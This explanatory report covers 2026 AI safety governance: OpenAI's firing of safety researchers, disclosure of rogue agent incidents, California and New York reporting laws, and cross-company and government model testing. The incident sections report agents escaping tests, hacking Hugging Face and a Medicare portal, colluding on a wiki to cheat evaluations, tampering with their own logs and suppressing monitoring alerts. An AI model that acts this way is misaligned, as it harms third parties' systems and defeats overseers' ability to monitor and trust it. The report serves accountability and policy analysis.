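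The service is less useful when the answer depends on details the expert can't see, such as test results. The expert can say what results would be alarming, but the engineer has to judge whether the actual results are. AIWI also helps people find free legal help and offers grants towards their defence.

### The dismissals of autumn 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, the non-profit evaluator, to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. Mikita Balesni also worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

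The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed all three. A week later they published a four-page letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, and OpenAI responded publicly the next day.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It called the violations a significant breach of trust. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that a spokesperson described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and that it doesn't dismiss anyone for raising concerns. It has not disclosed which policies it says the three broke or what evidence it has.

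The researchers deny mishandling information, and each gave a different account of the reason OpenAI offered. Korbak said the company told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The three wrote in the letter that Korbak believed he was following OpenAI's policies and norms, at a time when the company was still working out its policies on the incident.

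Wang said the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she later asked. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

Balesni had been working on a commitment between companies to keep advanced models monitorable, meaning that people can follow and check what the models are doing. He said board members and executives supported this work, he kept his managers informed, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He also said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations.

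All three also denied leaking a story to The Information about OpenAI's newest models being harder to monitor.

| Question | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Did they break company policy? | Yes, after a thorough investigation | No, they acted within their jobs |
| Was contact with outside evaluators the reason? | It alleges misconduct beyond that contact | Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI told them so |
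| Did OpenAI punish them for their views on safety? | No | Balesni believes they put safety before OpenAI's near-term interests |
| Are remaining staff free to speak? | Yes, and OpenAI encourages it | Colleagues have become afraid to |

Neither side disputes that OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, or that it has praised their contributions and their willingness to challenge ideas. Both sides also say that advanced models should remain monitorable and that outside assessors should work with the company. AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI was finalising contracts with such assessors.

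The two accounts may also conflict less than the public argument suggests. If OpenAI was writing its rules during the investigation, Korbak could have followed the norms as he understood them while managers concluded that he had gone too far. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that the violations involved "accessing" information as well as handling it. That is consistent with the reason Wang says she heard, but doesn't show whether she opened the email by accident.

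Outsiders reacted differently before the facts were known. Congressman Greg Casar wrote that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, withheld judgement on the dismissals but doubted that the law would protect the three. He explained that California protects whistleblowers who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to private organisations or the press (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). He thought the law probably shouldn't protect the second group.

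Campaigners were much harsher. Koch (2026) wrote *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, and they said they had experience working in a frontier lab and helping AI whistleblowers. They pointed out that OpenAI had just signed the White House Accord, which requires an independent auditor or evaluator, and then reportedly dismissed people for sharing information with evaluators. That would be a serious contradiction if the researchers' account is complete, but the charge is much weaker if OpenAI is right that the misconduct went further.

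### Did the dismissals silence other staff?

The researchers wrote that the dismissals, and the way OpenAI communicated them, had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds. Someone still at the company sees three safety researchers leave abruptly and doesn't know what they did wrong. An employee whose job involves talking to METR might then say less to be safe, and could withhold a useful warning as well as a real secret. OpenAI could reduce this effect by explaining in general terms which kinds of sharing it forbids, without disclosing anyone's personnel records.

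However, there is little evidence that staff have gone quiet. It comes from three people who had already left and were in a dispute with the company. They may have heard directly from worried colleagues, but nobody has published a survey of staff from before and after the dismissals. Forlini describes continuing controversy within OpenAI, so at least some people were still arguing.

The episode also provides little evidence of how well the formal reporting policy works, because the dispute is over how the three handled information in their work, not how OpenAI treated a report to the Integrity Line. It does show a gap in the policy's coverage. Safety staff increasingly need to talk to outside evaluators, who are neither government agencies nor colleagues, but neither the policy's routes for reporting outside the company nor the law that Bullock described protects those conversations.

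The timing also can't settle whether OpenAI retaliated. CNBC found that all three had posted on X in September, either calling for AI companies to slow down or raising safety concerns. It is hard to infer much from those posts without knowing how many of their colleagues posted similar things and kept their jobs.

Wang said the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out under suspicious circumstances. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported that in 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety, for allegedly leaking information. Five such dismissals look like a pattern, but OpenAI may also have dismissed people in other teams for leaks that attracted no press. A fair comparison would need the dismissal rates for safety staff and for everyone else.

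OpenAI could provide better evidence by publishing the number of reports it received each quarter and the share made anonymously. If total reports fell after October and a larger share were anonymous, that would suggest people were afraid to raise concerns, especially if other developers saw no such change. A fall in total reports alone would be ambiguous. An outside reviewer could also examine the investigation file and publish a conclusion without revealing confidential details. Bot Mutiny had identified no such review by 11 October.

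### Speaking outside company channels

Some insiders go to journalists instead. AIWI counted 16 cases in the year or so to February 2026 in which people raised AI safety concerns anonymously through the press, compared with six earlier cases, spread over several years, in which people eventually gave their names. The increase could mean that staff trust internal channels less, but the press was also paying more attention to AI, and recent cases are easier to find. A journalist who covered the Edward Snowden disclosures writes in Transformer that almost all whistleblowers come to the media only after an official channel has failed them.

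Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and spoke publicly under their own name. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public testimony followed, and CBS News used the word "whistleblower" in its coverage.

Company channels are badly suited to a warning like Coxon's. A compliance team can investigate a skipped test and order someone to run it, but it can't investigate a rival and is unlikely to conclude that its own employer should stop building more powerful models. Speaking publicly let Coxon reach legislators and voters, who could act on the whole industry. But outsiders can check a claim about a particular test much more easily than a judgement that two companies are irresponsible.

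Leaving also removed the risk of dismissal, though a former employee can still be bound by confidentiality terms. If Anthropic's survey answer was accurate, Coxon was freer to criticise the company than someone who left OpenAI in early 2024 with equity at stake. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, expressed such fears without resigning. After Coxon's warning, he publicly put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, while judging current models to be low-risk.

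## Disclosure of the 2026 AI agent incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several developers entered third-party computer systems without permission, mostly while the developers were training or testing the agents. The developers had made general promises of openness, and these incidents show what they did when they had something embarrassing to disclose.

| Incident | When it happened | Who made it public, and when | Time to publication | What brought it out |
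|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | 8–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July | 3 days after the attack, and 8 days for OpenAI's role | The victim, then OpenAI voluntarily |
| German-language wiki (OpenAI's agents) | May–June 2026 | Outside researchers and Reuters on 4 September | At least two months | Outsiders |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI's agent) | 19 June 2026 | The Australian government, by 24 September | About 14 weeks | A private notice from OpenAI, then the government |
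| US government websites (OpenAI's agents) | Before late September 2026 | OpenAI and outside researchers on 25 September | Unclear | OpenAI's own review, and outsiders |
| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | Earlier in 2026 | Anthropic on 30 July | Up to seven months | Anthropic's voluntary review |
| A fourth organisation (Anthropic's model) | January 2026 | Anthropic on 9 September | About eight months | A wider voluntary review |

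Before it signed the White House Accord, Meta also disclosed that models under test had reached outside their test environment. No AI law is known to have forced the disclosure of any of these cases.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days after the announcement, OpenAI said its models were behind the breach.

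For most of those five days, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were behind the attack. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates from the company's own investigation. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

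OpenAI therefore disclosed quickly once it knew, and better monitoring would have saved more time than a stricter promise to disclose. But by then Hugging Face had published its notice and called in the authorities, so staying silent would have been risky for OpenAI. The case is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would disclose an incident that nobody else had noticed.

The details took longer to emerge. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that other AI executives were demanding more information and that OpenAI had promised a technical report, without giving a date. Hugging Face published an in-depth account on 29 July. OpenAI had by then offered only seven bullet points, according to the headline of Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). OpenAI also revealed that its agents had got into accounts on four other public services, according to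 eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026).

OpenAI kept its promise on 26 August by publishing a 37-page report. The company admitted that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, a fact a company would prefer not to disclose. But it left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents, so readers can't judge how far those instructions contributed. Forlini also found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's, which was a few pages shorter but included code and evidence from the company's systems.

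### The German-language wiki

The wiki incident is a better test of voluntary disclosure because no outsider knew about it for months. DseWiki, a site for software developers, had received about 20 edits in ten years. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits between May and June. The agents used the site to swap tips on cheating on the tests OpenAI was giving them.

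Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on the episode on 4 September, and Reuters covered it the same day. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied its lawyers had pressured anyone, but this denial doesn't cover the executives. The allegations remain unproven. OpenAI could have settled part of the matter by disclosing when it learned of the wiki, but its statement gave no date.

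OpenAI argued in its defense that the wiki was similar to cases of misalignment it had already disclosed, and that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. It is largely right about the standard. The G7 code calls for developers to work towards sharing information about incidents, and the 2023 White House commitments cover dangerous capabilities, but neither defines which events a company must make public or how soon. A company that keeps quiet about an incident can therefore claim that it has broken no promise. But OpenAI was still free to disclose the incident, and it had just seen how much interest the Hugging Face case attracted.

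Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. The dates aren't public, so it is uncertain whether staff already knew about the wiki when the company refused. If they did, this is the clearest example among these incidents of OpenAI withholding relevant information from people who had asked for it.

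OpenAI sent the European Commission a report on the wiki. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had received the report but would not say when. The AI Act and the EU code that OpenAI signed require prompt reports of serious incidents, so the report may show that a legal duty worked where voluntary promises had not. But OpenAI may have sent it only after Reuters began asking questions, or as a precaution, since it isn't clear that a hijacked wiki counts as a serious incident. Even a prompt report would have informed regulators but not the public.

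On 5 September, OpenAI promised that within weeks it would publish a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. By 25 September it had introduced one, along with six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. This meant OpenAI had kept both specific promises it made that summer, to publish the technical report and the framework. Each promise was for a named document that journalists were waiting for, so a failure to deliver would have been easy to notice.

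### The Medicare portal and US government websites

The best-documented delay concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in response to a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged them into a timeline.

An OpenAI agent with a task to research medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal on 19 June and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The government had made the breach public by 24 September, when Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported it. The 97 days divide roughly as follows:

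54 days to find it + 29 days to tell the agency + 14 days to tell the public = 97 days

A disclosure rule could do little about the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet found the breach. The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to work out what the agent had done, but it could have sent a short warning first. It eventually wrote to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency saw the message for almost 36 hours.

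OpenAI's email was reasonably informative. It described what the agent had been able to do, said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese nevertheless criticised the company's response. Australian officials were slow too, as word reached the prime minister's office nine days after OpenAI's email. In the released messages, government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A government that has suffered a breach may have its own reasons to delay making it public.

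OpenAI's disclosure about American government websites had a shorter delay between notice and publication, though the events were also less serious. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had used public information on two SEC websites and data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had reached private accounts or changed anything.

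On the same day, Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had made a crude, failed attempt to hack a Department of Education website. The department found no evidence that the attempt had affected its site. Transluce also found unauthorised or unintended use of other federal and state sites, though it couldn't clearly attribute all of this to OpenAI.

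Transluce had already given OpenAI some of its data, so it is hard to say how much of that day's disclosure was voluntary. OpenAI was doing its own review and notifying organisations, but it also knew that an outside group had evidence about some of the same activity.

### Anthropic's four cases

After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which a model had got into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so the company counted three incidents. That is one run in about 23,500:

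141,006 ÷ 6 = 23,501

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner, Irregular, left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. The incidents had gone undetected until then, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

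This is the best evidence from the summer that disclosure by one company can improve practice at another. Anthropic might have searched its records eventually, but it found the incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to look. Without that disclosure, the three organisations might have learned about the intrusions much later.

The first search also missed a case. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside system in January. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 September, after extending its search to 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company found no further cases.

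Anthropic deserves credit for publicly correcting its own count. But the search relied on AI agents to read the transcripts, and outsiders can't repeat it, so the total of four depends on the company's tools and honesty. The total also can't be compared fairly with other developers' totals, since a company that never searched its records would have nothing to disclose.

### What outside investigators added

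OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to investigate the Hugging Face incident. It gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. They identified 1,200 agents that had communicated through an unauthorised message board, in a 91-page analysis published the same day as OpenAI's own report. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

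METR and Redwood also found that the agents could already produce answers to the test, and that they broke into Hugging Face to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Many news reports had said that the agents broke in to steal the answers. The agents had also tampered with logs of their own actions. The difference in motive matters for safety because a company trying to prevent concealment would have to protect its records from its own models, instead of just hiding test answers better.

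OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 7 and 13 July. The agents had used the wiki in May and June, so METR and Redwood could have missed it even if they did their job perfectly. Their report came out nine days before the wiki story. If the employees who told Reuters they had known for weeks were right, people at OpenAI were aware of another incident when the company published what looked like a full independent account of its agents' misconduct. METR called OpenAI's cooperation an excellent precedent, which is fair with respect to transcript access, but it would be a better precedent if investigators could also ask for material on related incidents.

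The Nightingale Collective had no such limits, because it didn't need OpenAI's permission. Its researchers rebuilt deleted wiki pages from the site's public edit history. Transluce also worked from data on the open web. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that by 9 September, researchers had found that OpenAI's agents had reached at least 12 more websites.

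Uninvited investigators can choose what to examine, but they see only the traces that agents leave in public. They couldn't have found out why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and without a developer's records they sometimes can't tell whose agents they are looking at. They would also miss an intrusion that left no public trace, such as the one into the Medicare portal.

### What SB 53 requires

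California's SB 53 was in force throughout these events. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, secures unreleased model weights and responds to critical safety incidents. It must also cover risks from models the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight.

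All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

These reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary without naming companies. So even if the Hugging Face incident had met the reporting threshold, SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to tell the public.

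### Why the Hugging Face incident fell below the threshold

The state said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports. The reason lies in the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts:

| What counts under SB 53 | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
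| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No reported harm on that scale |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was reported hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The Hugging Face attack fell far short of the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage in SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. The third part of the definition requires a physical injury, so agents could take over a company's entire network without meeting it, even though the rest of its wording seems to describe what happened.

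The fourth part, which covers deception, requires no injury. It is relevant because METR and Redwood found that the agents altered records of their own behaviour. However, the law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exclusion may not apply, since OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. But the agents were mainly trying to fool a scoring system, and lawyers could disagree about whether that counts as one of the developer's controls. The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The wording allows the argument that hundreds of agents cooperating to break into a company and hide their tracks demonstrate such a risk, although the state reads the law more cautiously.

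Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill that he vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to report certain incidents within 72 hours if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. These included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. The bill might have covered the Hugging Face attack, though OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack raised the risk of a much larger disaster.

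### Shorter deadlines and outside audits

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to the news site The Paypers. Two of the OpenAI cases are dated precisely enough to show what difference this deadline could make. The table below treats both incidents as if they had been reportable and counts from the day by which OpenAI knew about each.

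| Case | OpenAI knew by | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July | 4 August | Announced its role on 21 July |
| Medicare portal | 12 August | 15 August | 27 August | Emailed the agency on 10 September |

OpenAI would have met both deadlines in the Hugging Face incident but neither in the Medicare incident. Meeting California's longer deadline would have brought the Medicare notice forward by two weeks, and meeting New York's would have brought it forward by nearly four. Earlier notice matters most while the weakness is unfixed, because someone else could exploit it.

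However, a deadline has no effect on an incident that the law doesn't cover. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far wouldn't cover these events. He wants legislators to expand those laws so that the public hears about the next incident, whichever company causes it. If he is right, widening the definition of an incident would have made a much bigger difference in 2026 than shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours.

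An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor with access to a company's incident records could find an event that the company had logged but told nobody about. A reporting deadline can't expose such an event, because the state has no way of knowing that the deadline applies. But an annual audit could come many months after the event, so it would be more useful for catching concealment than for warning victims.

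### How to make reporting laws work

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, advises California on implementing SB 53. The law is meant to trust companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify what they say. Legislating too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed. A law that produces evidence about AI risks should help legislators write better laws later.

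Incident reports are an important part of that evidence, but the 2026 incidents produced very little of it through SB 53. The Carnegie report urges California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents and to build its capacity for evaluation. It also lists how to sort incoming reports as one of the choices that will affect how well the law works.

The main difficulty with a lower reporting threshold is sorting serious incidents from minor ones. If California required a report whenever an agent used a website in an unintended way, officials would receive many reports of incidents like OpenAI's visits to public SEC pages, and might overlook one like the Medicare breach. A rule limited to unauthorised access to non-public systems would have covered the Medicare, Hugging Face and all four Anthropic incidents, while excluding most routine browsing. It would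 probably have missed the wiki incident, because anyone could edit the wiki. To include that incident, the rule would also need to cover agents that coordinate to evade their developer's tests.

Three people who worked on the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations with a stake in its conclusions: one writer to Anthropic, an adviser to OpenAI, and another writer to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The report discloses these moves. They are a reason to check whether its proposals favour developers or the state, but they also reflect how few people know both the technology and the law.

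### The subpoenas and the lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used other powers to investigate. His office subpoenaed OpenAI for evidence and sued the company on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of withholding details of all the incidents it knows about.

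In the lawsuit, California claims that OpenAI deceived people about safety and that its development of dangerous models without adequate safeguards is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers the public at large. Neither claim depends on showing that an incident met SB 53's reporting threshold. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

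OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and its new disclosure framework, and said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general. The two sides may be describing different things, since OpenAI has published a great deal about Hugging Face but could still have withheld a complete list of incidents. The court has yet to test Bonta's allegations.

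Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. The complaint cites the company's October report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that publishing such findings is dangerous, so the lawsuit could make companies less transparent even if it makes them more careful.

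California could borrow from aviation's reporting scheme by reducing penalties for developers that report an incident on time and increasing them for those that hide one. For that to work, the state would need a way to find hidden incidents. The lawsuit may provide one in OpenAI's case, because a judge can order the company to hand over records it did not produce in response to the subpoenas.

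## Testing and information sharing across companies, governments and outside evaluators

Reporting laws and lawsuits deal with failures that have already happened. To catch problems earlier, developers also test one another's models, let governments and independent evaluators test them, or share warnings. Much of this work is confidential. The best evidence that it matters is a finding the public would not otherwise have seen, or a flaw a company would not otherwise have fixed.

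### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results in August. A company's own tests tend to cover the failures its staff have already imagined. Anthropic, quoted in VentureBeat, argued for sharing findings because there are too many possible test scenarios for any single team to explore.

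OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. It used Anthropic's public API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that sit outside the models and would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI's tests fell into four groups:

| What OpenAI tested | Main findings |
|---|---|
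| Whether a model keeps to its original instructions when a user tries to override them | Both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 got a perfect score of 1.000 for protecting a secret password |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Hallucination, or stating falsehoods as fact | The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused less often but hallucinated more |
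| Scheming, such as deceiving people to reach a goal | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall |

The hallucination results are hard to turn into a ranking. In an invented example, one model refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets 12 of the other 30 right, while another refuses 10 and gets 50 of the other 90 right. The first gives 18 false answers and the second gives 40, but the second also gives more than four times as many correct ones. A hospital might prefer the first model because it gives fewer false answers, while someone writing a quiz might prefer the second.

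OpenAI warned readers against exact comparisons. In one test, it replayed conversations that human testers had developed to break particular OpenAI models. The Claude models did better than o3, but attacks developed against Claude might have been more effective. Automatic grading also caused errors. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models did about as well as o3 once OpenAI accounted for the grading mistakes.

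Rivals have a motive to look hard for each other's flaws, but also a motive to go easy, because each knows that the other is about to publish a report on its models. OpenAI's report doesn't read as promotional, since it credits Claude with the best results on conflicting instructions. It also includes a case in which Opus 4 recognised an attack, reasoned that it should not reveal a password, and revealed it anyway. Without the exercise, outsiders would probably not have seen how one developer's private tests worked on another's models.

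There is much less evidence that the exercise changed either company's models. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found, such as cooperation with people who wanted to misuse a model, generally matched problems OpenAI was already working on. It said GPT-5, which it released shortly before publishing the results, had improved in several of these areas. OpenAI credits part of the improvement to its own new training technique, so Anthropic's tests may have contributed nothing. Every model in the exercise was already available to the public, so the results couldn't have delayed their release either.

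OpenAI called the exercise a pilot and wrote that more standardised testing tools would make future rounds easier. To find out whether the weaknesses are shrinking, the companies would need to repeat the same tests on each new generation of models.

### How outside evaluators get access

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models for their governments. Both depend on voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American body in August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. A new government can therefore change what the evaluators look for.

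Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced them as an expansion of this work. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, CAISI can evaluate models before and after release, and developers may give it versions with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators can use these versions to see what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. Testing the finished product shows how hard the safeguards are to get past, but evaluators can't easily tell from that alone whether the model would be harmless without them.

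Evaluators and companies negotiate over the choice of tests, and a company can refuse the access that a proposed test requires. In 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, but OpenAI's own policies defined what counted as misuse, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI then built custom versions of its systems in response to the institute's findings, so the findings influenced later tests. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards.

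Outside evaluators' access can extend well beyond a single launch. UK AISI's work with OpenAI began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar collaboration, which began with consultations and grew into continuing access at several stages of development. Longer access lets evaluators check whether a fix works, which they can't do with only a few days before release.

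OpenAI and Anthropic gave the main public account of the 2025 work. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both referred readers to the companies' websites for the details. UK AISI sometimes publishes its own account, as it did in August 2026 after models went beyond the limits of one of its tests. But reporting an accident in its own testing is easier than publishing a damaging finding over a developer's objections. An agreement would protect the public better if it let the evaluator publish at least a summary without the developer's consent.

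Developers also work with private evaluators. Anthropic names METR and the two government bodies among the organisations that have tested its models. METR can't compel a company to cooperate, and in the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI decided which dates METR could examine.

### Flaws that OpenAI fixed

In July 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. CAISI had early access to the product and kept testing it after its release. In certain circumstances, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker control the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported the flaws immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

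OpenAI and CyberScoop disagree about who first underestimated the flaws. OpenAI writes that CAISI's team initially thought the flaws were useless to attackers, then found a way to exploit them. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's engineers were the ones who initially thought this. If CyberScoop is right, OpenAI might have left the flaws in place without CAISI's work. Even on OpenAI's account, the discovery required people who understood both ordinary cybersecurity and AI agents. Someone else, possibly an attacker, might eventually have found the same flaws.

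UK AISI's work led to a wider range of changes. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing its products and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or retraining classifiers, the models that flag dangerous content. After several rounds of this, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find an attack that worked across the whole system, and its attempts set off many warnings. OpenAI reports that the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger.

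This is better evidence than a count of meetings or reports because it concerns how well the safeguards worked. It would be stronger if OpenAI had reported the success rates of the same attacks before and after the changes. The evaluators had information and access that ordinary attackers lack, so their results don't directly show how often a real attack would succeed. NIST agreed that the work had led to concrete security improvements, but it cited the companies' own posts, and its testing centre benefits from being seen as useful.

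Government agencies can also bring knowledge that companies don't have. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier that helps detect nuclear misuse, and now uses it on conversations with Claude. Anthropic wrote that early data suggested the classifier worked well, and planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

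Meserole (2026), executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, told a congressional subcommittee that the Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All the members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share warnings about their models. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information: weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

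If Google found a jailbreak that worked on its Gemini model, it could send the jailbreak to the other five members of the Frontier Model Forum. They could try it on their own models and block it before attackers discovered it. The Forum distinguishes this from reporting incidents to an authority, because sharing can start before anyone suffers harm. But if a member ignored a warning, regulators might not find out.

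About a year after the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the shared information to develop guidance and test data on cyber and biological risks. The update stated that sharing had supported members' efforts to make their models safer, but it did not give the number of warnings shared or an example of a member changing a model in response to one.

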